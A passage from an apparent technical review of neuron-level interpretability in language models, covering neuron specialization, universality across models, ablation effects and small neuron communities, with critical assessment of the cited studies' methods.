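Gerstner and Schütze also applied the older roles to OLMo-7B. Of its 352,256 neurons, 349,521 fit none of these roles. The other 2,735 were 1,319 prediction, 410 suppression, 1,000 partition, 4 attention deactivation and 2 entropy neurons.

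These counts depend heavily on the cutoffs. Gerstner and Schütze fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, then required an excess kurtosis of about 231 for prediction and suppression so that the groups would not overlap. With a lower threshold, more neurons would have been assigned a role. They also had to guess which neurons predict and which suppress, because a gated neuron can do either, depending on the sign of its activation.

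The table shows how the two schemes line up.

| Input-output class | Neurons | With an older role |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 260 | 8% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 0.2% |
| Depletion | 847 | 36% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 1% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 2% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 0.8% |

The newer scheme assigns every neuron to a class, but 55 percent are in the orthogonal output class, which means only that neither cosine reached the cutoff. The two schemes are nearly independent for most neurons. The exception is the depletion class, where more than a third of the neurons also have a role in the older scheme, perhaps because depletion, prediction and partition neurons all tend to be in the last layers.

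Both entropy neurons in OLMo-7B are conditional depletion neurons, which usually shrink the component they detect. If that component lies in directions that have little effect on the token logits, the normalization divisor gets smaller and the model becomes more confident. The input-output class therefore suggests whether these two neurons usually raise or lower confidence, which we could not infer from the output vector alone.

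### What a weight-based label establishes

A label based on weights describes what a neuron would do if it were active, but the direction of the effect can still depend on the input. Gerstner and Schütze describe a depletion neuron in OLMo-7B that makes the model less likely to predict "again" in some contexts. After the word "once", where "again" is plausible, its gate product is slightly negative. SiLU keeps this sign, so the neuron reinforces "again" instead.

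A weight-based label also cannot reflect a change in how the model uses a neuron. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times in a row. Each pass uses the same weights, so the share of prediction and suppression neurons necessarily stays constant. The paper therefore relies mainly on measures that depend on the input.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from weights than they can support. Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models. The paper found that the two share most of their entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference. But these neurons could be more active after post-training, so ruling them out would also require comparing their activations.

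Weights can still help predict activations. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) approximated six attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as a weighted average over the preceding text. Each word in the vocabulary then makes a fixed contribution to each neuron's input, which Gibson calculated from the weights and a single sample text. For one neuron, words such as "favour", "colour" and "BBC" contribute in one direction, and "favor", "color" and "Texas" in the other, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method can find neurons that were never active on the sample text, but it works only for the first layer, where the heads take the words directly as input.

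For later layers, ROTATE's channels offer a similar test. Avrahamy and colleagues took texts that strongly activated a neuron and asked a language model to pick the best explanation from five channel descriptions, one from that neuron and four from others. It chose correctly 49 to 60 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The channels came from the weights alone, but the model that wrote the descriptions also received texts that activated the neuron, so the result overstates what can be predicted from the weights alone.

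## How specialization arises in training and changes with model size

Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary text, so researchers can't check a language model's specialization scores against the truth. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small networks on synthetic data with a known number of clusters, then checking whether individual neurons had specialized in one cluster.

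### Networks trained on known clusters

In the first experiment, each input is a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the seventh number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 numbers are random, and only one of them matters in each cluster. In cluster 7, the network has to predict a fixed function of the 32nd number, such as its sine. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and learns from 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

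The *specialization score* uses only a neuron's input weights $w_j$. It measures how much of their length lies along the two directions that matter for a single cluster, namely the cluster's mean $\mu_c$ and the direction $v_c$ that determines the answer:

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2+(w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\|w_j\|} .$$

Both directions have length 1. If a neuron has a weight of 3 on number 7, a weight of 4 on number 32 and weights with a combined length of 2 on everything else, its score is $5/\sqrt{29}$, or 0.93. Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialized if it scores at least 0.9. In a gated neuron, both input vectors must align with the same cluster.

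The *monosemanticity score* uses activations instead. For a neuron specialized in cluster $c$, it is the share of "activation energy", or mean squared activation, that comes from that cluster:

$$M_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid c]}{\sum_r \mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid r]} .$$

If code is the cluster and every activation equals its domain mean, the four neurons from the first section have energy shares of 1 (A), 0.5 (B), 0.25 (C) and 0.73 (D). D now ranks above B, although its lifetime sparseness was lower (0.36 against 0.67). Half of B's energy comes from maths, while D's weaker responses to the other three domains become small when squared. Squaring also removes the arbitrary sign of gated neurons.

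| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized (% of active) | Mean monosemanticity score | Score above 0.5 (% of specialized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.654 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.442 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.945 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.665 | 71.8 |
| Chance | – | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

ReGLU is a gated neuron with ReLU in place of SiLU. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 percent of a layer's importance, calculated from the sizes of the input and output weights. The chance level for specialization is found by randomizing the direction of each active neuron's weights within the first and second groups of 25 numbers, while keeping their length in each group. In 5,000 repetitions per network, no neuron reached a specialization of 0.9.

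The ReLU network has more specialized neurons than the GELU network, about 609 compared with 335. But the percentage of active neurons that are specialized is five times as high in the GELU network, because the ReLU network has nine times as many active neurons, most of them unspecialized. Specialization doesn't track accuracy. The SwiGLU network had by far the lowest prediction error but led on neither score.

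More than half of the specialized GELU neurons get most of their activation energy from other clusters. This can happen because a neuron with all of its weight on number 32 has a perfect specialization score, but number 32 varies in the same way in every cluster, so the neuron would be equally active in all 25 and have a monosemanticity score of 0.04. To be active only in cluster 7, it also needs a weight on number 7 and a negative constant term that keeps it inactive in the others. The specialization score leaves out the constant term, so it can't measure when a neuron is active.

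A harder experiment used 50 clusters and 40 numbers per input, so the clusters' directions overlapped and each no longer lined up with a single input number. Between 22 and 75 percent of active neurons were still specialized, depending on the activation function. The mean monosemanticity score rose to 0.97 for ReLU, 0.99 for ReGLU and 0.66 for GELU, but stayed at about 0.66 for SwiGLU.

All of these networks have a single hidden layer, without attention or a residual stream. They also have 4,096 neurons for at most 50 clusters, so no neuron needs to represent more than one cluster. A language model probably represents more features than it has neurons. So the experiments show that ordinary training can produce monosemantic neurons when neurons far outnumber features, but not that it does so in a transformer.

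### Why a neuron specializes in one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that neurons specialize in a simplified version of the problem, with ReLU neurons and very small starting weights. Because the network's output is almost zero at first, the neurons hardly affect each other's training. Each one turns toward the direction in which its own activation correlates most strongly with the right answer. If the target is the same cubic function in every cluster, and $b_c$ and $\rho_c$ are the neuron's components along $\mu_c$ and $v_c$, this correlation is proportional, apart from its sign, to

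$$\sum_c b_c\,\varphi(b_c)\,\rho_c^3 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve. Suppose a neuron of length 1 has components of 0.5 and 0.87 in one cluster and none in the others. Dividing its weights equally between two clusters would reduce the components to about 0.35 and 0.61 in each, and the total correlation would drop by about half. Neurons that mix clusters are therefore unstable, and almost every random starting point leads to a single cluster. The starting direction determines which one, with equal chances for each. By their formula, about 200 neurons are enough to cover all 25 clusters with 99 percent probability.

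The proof covers only early training and only the weights, so it does not establish that the neurons become monosemantic. The experiments also used very small starting weights, so they do not show how much neurons would specialize with more typical ones.

Specialization helps these networks learn from less data. A method that looks for a single set of useful directions for all inputs did about as well as the neural networks with one or two clusters, but much worse with 50, because different inputs depended on different directions. The proof complicates Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that specialized neurons form only where the training data uses separate sets of tokens. Its clusters overlap so much that a single input may not be enough to tell which one it came from, but the neurons still specialize because each cluster requires a different prediction.

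### Whether specialization needs a nonlinearity

The usual explanation for why individual neurons can be meaningful is that the nonlinearity makes them a privileged basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, the second layer can undo any rotation of the first, so a single neuron could represent anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that a nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

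*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the role of the nonlinearity by designing activation functions that single out axes other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes rather than the neuron axes, so the activation function evidently determined which directions became special in these networks.

A nonlinearity may not be necessary for specialization, though. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain responses to photographs from the layer outputs of several image models. They then measured how well the coordinates with the largest weights predicted the responses on their own. In some vision transformers, the original coordinates did much better than randomly rotated ones, and about as well as the principal components, the directions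 along which the activations vary most. If the useful information were spread evenly, the original coordinates would have done no better than the rotated ones.

Training affected specialization more than architecture did, and the same vision transformer showed more specialization after training on captions or without labels than after training to classify images. Robinson and Bonner studied only one person's brain scans, however, and their units are not feed-forward neurons. The output of a transformer layer is the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity of its own. A few coordinates with unusually large values, like the outlier dimensions in language models, might also account for part of the result.

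They suggest the optimizer as an alternative cause. Common optimizers such as Adam keep a separate record of past gradients for each weight and use it to scale that weight's steps. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Plain gradient descent changes the first weight four times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (4.1, 0), Adam changes only the first weight, which in the original axes is a step with a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Training therefore depends on the choice of axes, even in the residual stream, where the architecture gives no axis a special role.

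The optimizer can't be the only cause of specialization in Abedsoltan and colleagues' networks. They too trained with Adam, and in their first experiment the important directions lay exactly along the axes. But neurons also specialized when the directions did not follow the axes, and the proof assumes plain gradient descent.

### Neurons that recur across models

Researchers can look for neurons that recur across independently trained language models, a property called *universality*. They assume that a shared neuron reflects something in the data and not an accident of one training run. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other training runs, then subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated layer. They counted the neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons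 (1.3 percent) were universal, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 small. A neuron's closest match in another run tended to be at a similar depth.

Dravid and colleagues compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and called the shared neurons *Rosetta neurons*. They ran the same 10 million tokens of text through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other. Since models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over the shortest stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

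The number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the models. If $x$ is the number of neurons in a model, the number of shared neurons is roughly

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha} ,$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7, for language models from 100 million to 30 billion parameters. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by 60 percent. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range. The curves fit the data closely, but each one is based on only three to six model sizes. The image model DINOv3 did not follow the pattern at all. Dravid and colleagues suspect that its training method, which restricts how its intermediate representations can change, is the reason.

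Two controls suggest that the matching method does not cause the growth. Untrained models had few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size. Shuffling the text positions in one of the trained models also left only about 20 to 100 matches.

However, matching requires no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak. In Pythia-160M, 3,156 of 36,864 neurons (8.6 percent) had a match in a second training run, but only 1.3 percent were universal by Gurnee and colleagues' stricter standard. The low counts in the controls do not show how many matches are weak. If the correlations between two equally large models were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a mutual match by chance. The controls may be far below this because a few neurons were the closest counterpart of many others, which leaves most neurons without a mutual match. A further control, using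 a randomly rotated layer, would test whether neurons match better than arbitrary directions do.

### When shared and specialized neurons appear

Dravid and colleagues compared two training runs of five small Pythia models at several stages to separate the effects of model size and training. All five models had seen the same amount of text at each stage. The table gives the number of shared neurons, with tokens in billions.

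| Model | Neurons | 0 tokens | 2 | 21 | 52 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 517 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 704 | 784 | 778 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,535 |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,156 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,178 |
| Exponent | – | 0.14 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The shared-neuron counts and the exponent hardly change from 52 billion tokens onward. Before that, the two largest models had many more shared neurons than they ended up with. The 410-million-parameter model lost more than 60 percent of its shared neurons between 2 and 21 billion tokens. Perhaps many neurons first learn the same simple statistics, such as which words are common, and later diverge.

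Studies that start later in training can miss this peak. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five training runs of GPT-2 small and found that universal neurons rose from 4.7 percent of all neurons a quarter of the way through training to 5.7 percent at three quarters. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were. The paper describes this as early emergence followed by steady growth, but its first checkpoint comes after 100,000 training steps, when the Pythia counts had long been stable.

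Other neurons seem much less stable. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked OLMoE's neurons by importance for different domains throughout training. After 20 billion tokens, the sets of top neurons overlapped by 71 percent within a domain and 21 percent across domains, and this gap barely changed during the rest of training. But the ranking of neurons at the first checkpoint correlated at only 0.34 with the ranking at the end of pre-training, so a neuron's label from one checkpoint may be wrong at another.

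20 billion tokens is already a lot of training, so the domains may not have been separate from the start. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found that final-layer neurons with a strong influence on rare tokens specialized gradually. These neurons were scattered across the layer rather than grouped in a separate block.

### A limited budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth of shared neurons with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among features. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of feature $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The score $s_r$ describes how cleanly one neuron isolates the feature. It is the variance that the feature contributes to that neuron, divided by the variance from everything else. They assume that training maximizes

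$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N ,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ a constant. The logarithm means that making a noisy signal cleaner helps more than further cleaning a signal that is already clear. The limit grows with $N$ because each neuron has only so much variance to divide among features.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. The ratio $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is therefore equal for all of these features, which gives

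$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0 ,$$

and zero for all less important features. The total isolation is roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

For example, let $\beta$ be 2 and the cutoff be 10. Feature 1 then has an isolation score of 99, feature 5 has 3 and feature 7 has about 1.04. If independently trained models share only neurons with scores above 1, they share seven. Raising the cutoff to 20 requires about four times as many neurons and increases the number shared to 14. The score of feature 5 rises from 3 to 15.

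An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, and any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit some value of it, so the observed growth only weakly supports the theory. Their simulations recovered the predicted exponents, but from artificial activations that they built from the same theory. The theory also assumes that models of every size have more features than neurons, and it does not explain how training would find the best allocation.

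### Whether shared neurons become more selective

The theory also predicts that as models grow, their shared neurons become more monosemantic while the rest remain polysemantic. Dravid and colleagues call this the *neuron polarization effect* and tested it with three proxies for monosemanticity.

In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average vocabulary-space kurtosis of shared neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed close to the value for a normal distribution. This measure has known limits, and a few extreme neurons could also have raised the average. Comparing medians would show whether they did. Shared neurons also vary in depth between models, which could affect the comparison because a neuron's output weights depend on its layer.

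The kurtosis of pre-activations, which the researchers could also compute for vision models, rose among shared neurons too. Part of the difference between shared and other neurons could come from how the researchers selected them. A few coinciding large values can produce a high correlation, so matching may favour neurons that are rarely but strongly active. This effect would not necessarily explain why the difference grows with model size.

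For vision models, the third measure was whether GPT-5.4 rated a neuron as monosemantic, based on the neuron's 20 strongest images. As model size increased, the proportion rated monosemantic rose among shared neurons and fell among the others. To check these ratings, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that GPT-5.4 can often identify something a neuron responds to, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else. Half of the test images were among the neuron's 25 strongest, so the test could easily miss a second, weaker response. When GPT-5.4 was given more images per neuron, it rated fewer neurons as monosemantic, but the gap between the two groups remained.

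The three measures have different weaknesses but all show a trend in the same direction, which makes polarization plausible. None of them gives a reliable count of monosemantic neurons.

### A shift toward code and maths

If larger models have room to isolate less important features, more of their shared neurons should respond to specialized text. Dravid and colleagues sorted the 20 passages that most strongly activated each shared neuron into categories, correcting for how common each category is. As Pythia and Qwen2.5 models grew larger, code and maths became more overrepresented, while general prose and conversation declined. Random samples of other neurons did not show the same shift. All Pythia models trained on the same data, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

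The categories are rather crude. "Maths" is a single collection of automatically generated exercises that makes up 3 percent of the text, while mathematical papers and programming questions count as "formal/scientific". Some of the new maths neurons may therefore detect the format of the exercises rather than mathematics in general.

Armstrong and colleagues also report that specialization increases with size, because removing language and code neurons did more damage in their larger models. But their three models come from three different families, and most of the apparent increase could also come from one language. Without the very large effect for Chinese, the average effect in Mistral-7B, the largest model, was about 1.6 nats, less than the overall average of 1.82 in the smallest model. The proportion of neurons with a strong preference did not rise steadily with size either.

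### What happens when researchers remove shared neurons

Dravid and colleagues set the 2,672 shared neurons of Pythia-160M, about 7 percent of its neurons, to zero. Perplexity rose sharply, much more than when they removed the same number of other neurons from the same layers. They report this test only for this model, so it does not show whether shared neurons become more or less important as models grow.

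The comparison also does not control for the size of each neuron's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have longer weight vectors than other neurons in the same layer. Removing them may do more damage because they contribute more to the layer's output, rather than because they are shared. Comparing shared neurons with unshared neurons that contribute equally would show whether sharing itself matters.

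Nandan and colleagues also found that removing universal neurons did far more damage than removing others, especially in the first layer. They describe the comparison group as all non-universal neurons, about 95 percent of the total, and report that removing them had minimal effect. Removing that many neurons would almost certainly ruin GPT-2, so the group was probably much smaller.

### The JavaScript neuron

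In their most practical test, Dravid and colleagues selected training data using the two JavaScript neurons from Pythia-6.9B described earlier, only one of which is shared with another model family. Each had the strongest normalized response of its kind, shared or unshared, among the neurons a language model had labelled as responding to JavaScript. The test therefore shows what a very good shared neuron can do, not what a typical one can do.

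They then trained a GPT-2 model on the functions that each neuron had selected and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript.

| Training data | F1 score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the neuron without a counterpart | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the shared neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

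The shared neuron's selection was as useful as the true JavaScript data, though random code in several languages provided most of the improvement. The selection from the neuron without a counterpart was much more useful than random selection despite that neuron's poor F1 score, probably because it included PHP and other web code that resembles JavaScript. F1 counts those functions as errors, so it overstates the difference in usefulness between the two neurons.

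Pythia-6.9B also scored 0.98 at identifying JavaScript when the researchers prompted it to name the programming language of each function, matching the neuron's score. The neuron's main advantage was speed. It is in layer 16 of 32, so the researchers could skip the later layers and process twice as many functions per second.

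## Single neurons compared with groups of neurons

Pythia's JavaScript neuron was useful for selecting training data, but Dravid and colleagues did not test whether the neuron is necessary for the model to write JavaScript. If many other neurons respond to the same code, removing this one might change almost nothing, and a claim about its function would really be about the group. Two studies from November 2026 suggest very different minimum sizes for such a group.

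### Effects too small to measure

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied four small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, that solve maths problems step by step. Two are from DeepSeek and two are from Qwen. The single-neuron results come from only one model family. The smallest DeepSeek model has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, 8,960 in each layer.

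Mishra measured a neuron's importance by how much removing it raised the loss on the words of the model's own reasoning about grade-school maths problems. The loss on the final answer would be a poor measure, because the answer usually appears in the reasoning before the model repeats it. With the reasoning in context, the loss on the answer was at most 0.0036 nats in all four models.

Removing one neuron has an effect so small that rounding errors can hide it. Mishra found the *measurement floor*, the smallest effect that stands out from such errors, by perturbing the model by about the size of a rounding error and recording how much the loss changed. The floor was 0.0001 nats, and the median effect of removing a single neuron was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of the floor.

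Mishra then scored neurons on each half of the problems and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings match exactly.

| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. The negative value for groups of three must be noise, since there is no reason for the two halves to disagree systematically. The correlations are therefore themselves imprecise, and 100 is only a rough threshold.

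The effects of removing single neurons also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the change in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the changes from removing each neuron separately. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, as if removing one neuron usually improved the model slightly, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

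Mishra calls this *cancellation*, but if helpful and harmful neurons cancelled, their separate effects should also cancel in the sum. Fifty negative sums out of 50 look more like an error shared by all the measurements. Each neuron's effect is a difference from a baseline loss. If rounding made that baseline 0.00002 nats too high, each neuron's effect would be 0.00002 too low and the sum of 100 would be 0.002 too low, but the group's effect would include the error only once. Mishra also reports that the gradient-based estimates for neurons correlated at only 0.65 with real ablation, too low to pass the study's own check. The experiment shows that this loss cannot be used to rank typical neurons, but it is weak evidence that their effects cancel.

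When Mishra removed the top 1 percent of neurons by estimated importance, the loss rose by 0.70 nats. Removing random groups of 1 to 10 percent raised it by at most 0.085 nats. A purely random ranking could not have produced this difference, so the scores must identify some neurons that matter, at least collectively, even if the order of the rest is arbitrary. Mishra also ranked neurons by how much more they mattered for reasoning than for other text. Removing the top 1 percent of that ranking raised the loss less, by 0.42 nats.

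### Finding groups that recur

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together again and again. They call these groups *neuron communities*. They ran the model on 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and maths texts, and scored each neuron at the last token by

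$$a = \left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right| ,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next token. This is activation times gradient without its sign. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt.

They then built a graph that connects two neurons if both made these lists on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict. For example, two unrelated neurons that each appear on the lists for 1 percent of the 10 million prompts would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected one, so these two neurons would need about 1,250 joint appearances to be connected. Finally, they used an algorithm to divide the graph into groups with strong internal connections, ran it at six levels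 of detail, and pooled all groups of up to 128 neurons.

Neurons that often score highly together need not do anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested each community on new prompts by zero ablation at the last token. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} ,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the intervention. If the intact model is certain of a word, the divergence is 0.69 when its probability falls to 50 percent and 0.2 when it falls to 82 percent. A community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

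- *Necessity*: removing the community gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- *Layer necessity*: removing all feed-forward neurons in those layers gives at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency*: removing all of them except the community gives at most 0.2.

Without the layer test, any group would count as sufficient in layers that do not affect the prediction.

In the tests for layer necessity and sufficiency, the researchers never remove 17 "always on" neurons. A "sufficient" community is therefore sufficient only when these neurons are also kept. Each of the 17 ranked in the top five of its layer on more than 20 percent of prompts, so it cannot belong to one narrow behaviour. They resemble neuron C from the earlier example, which has zero selectivity but supplies most of its layer's output. Arora and colleagues had a similar problem in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where 12 neurons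 appeared in their results for every task and at many token positions. They excluded these 12 by hand, and at least three of them are also among the 17.

### Six neurons for "an"

One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts that end in "an". The intact model gave its top prediction a probability of 0.57 on average.

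| Neurons removed | Median divergence | Mean change in probability of the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All in the six layers except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All in the six layers except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

At this token, ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers almost reproduce the effect of all the others. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. After "Diagnostic services play an", removing the community changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Removing it had little effect on set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the earlier words determine the next one.

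Surprisingly, removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. Perhaps the other neurons promote words that fit the meaning regardless of their first letter, such as "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them.

To find out how the six neurons work together, the researchers tested every possible subset of them on 100 prompts. For each subset, they turned off all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

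| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing the six neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, whereas keeping one at a time would suggest that the neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect. Both results are correct, because the other five neurons can replace that neuron and it can nearly replace them. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

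Other communities are much less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This result justifies a claim about that individual neuron, even though it belongs to a group.

### How much of the model's behaviour small groups cover

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 percent of new prompts. This fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers required passes in at least four layers, and to 3.3 percent when they required twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7 percent of prompts. A community that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's neurons contribute at the last token, so these figures do not mean that the researchers can fully explain one prediction in ten.

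Some communities will pass by luck, because there are thousands of them and each can pass on any subset of its layers. To estimate how often this happens, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each neuron in its layer. In a smaller run, the shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent of prompts and the real ones covered 9.9 percent, so the real groupings matter. However, a shuffled community can also pass because it contains one very influential neuron.

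The researchers also compared per-neuron scores in the smaller run. When they selected neurons by activation size alone, the resulting communities covered 2.7 percent of prompts. Coverage was also 2.7 percent when they multiplied activation by the length of the output vector, which gives the contribution metric from the section on dominance. Using gradients alone gave 6.3 percent. Evidently, the neurons that add most to the residual stream often aren't the ones that determine the next word.

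A language model sorted the communities by function. About 42 percent complete common phrases, and another 20 percent suppress or promote particular tokens. Only 3 percent concern grammar, but these account for 15 percent of the covered prompts. Retrieval and computation, which include copying and arithmetic, account for 3 percent. The evidence for small groups is therefore strongest for local word choice. The method may have missed groups involved in longer computations, because it covers only the last token and some neurons in those groups would act at earlier tokens.

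### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Mishra averaged the loss over whole passages of reasoning, while Shilov and colleagues measured the change at single tokens where the group was likely to matter. The average rise in loss equals the divergence when the text is a random sample from the model's own predictions. If "an" makes up one token in 500, removing all six neurons would raise the average loss by about 5/500, or 0.01 nats, which is a hundred times Mishra's measurement floor. Removing one of the six raised the divergence by at most about 0.01, or 0.00002 nats averaged over all tokens, which is well below the floor and close to Mishra's median for a single neuron.

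Averaging can also hide an effect because positive and negative changes in loss can cancel out. A neuron that raises the loss by 0.01 nats on half of all tokens and lowers it by 0.01 on the other half has an average effect of zero. The divergence is never negative, so its average would reflect both changes. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the absolute change in loss for their confidence neurons.

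Redundancy explains why a group of neurons can have a much larger effect than its members' separate effects added together. It does not explain Mishra's negative sums, because interchangeable neurons should each have a small effect in the same direction as the group's.

The groups also differed. Shilov and colleagues chose neurons that score highly on the same prompts, while Mishra's groups of 100 seem to be arbitrary. If so, 100 is the number of ordinary neurons whose combined effect exceeds the noise in this experiment. A more precise measurement would lower that number, and it isn't an estimate of how many neurons a model uses for a particular job.

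### Whether a task has its own neurons

Researchers more often start from a task and look for its *circuit*, the set of units responsible for it. Li and Subramani found neuron circuits that were specific to a task but varied greatly between examples of that task (see the section on causal importance). Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 4 percent of those selected for a typical example. That share fell below 2 percent when neurons had to recur in three quarters of the examples, and was practically zero at 85 percent.

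Removing a task's own recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than removing another task's, by 29.4 percentage points with one attribution method and 26.8 with the other. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero widened these gaps to 36.1 and 30.7 points. The sets of neurons for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for two groups of science questions from the same benchmark.

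Low consistency may reflect how people define tasks rather than how models use neurons. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Removing the recurring neurons did not change accuracy. The names differ between examples, so the neurons that represent them probably differ too. The recurring neurons may represent only the sentence pattern. Redundancy could also lower consistency if different neurons in a group rank highest on different examples.

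This is a problem for any fixed list of "the neurons for" a broad task. It is less of a problem for the 46-task study from the section on specialization, because that study measured overlap between tasks by summing each neuron's score over all examples, and a neuron can have a high total without ranking highly in half of the examples.

### The case for learned features

Some researchers think that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis and that the features of sparse autoencoders are better, mainly because of superposition. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) write in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that explanations of neurons can fail when single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. If a model stores features as directions that each involve many neurons, scoring neurons one at a time will miss them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions.

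Early attempts to describe neurons supported this view. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 (1.7 percent) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation. However, an explanation could also fail because the neuron does something simple that GPT-4 did not recognize.

Features also scored higher than individual coordinates of the residual stream on the monosemanticity measures described earlier, but this comparison did not include feed-forward neurons.

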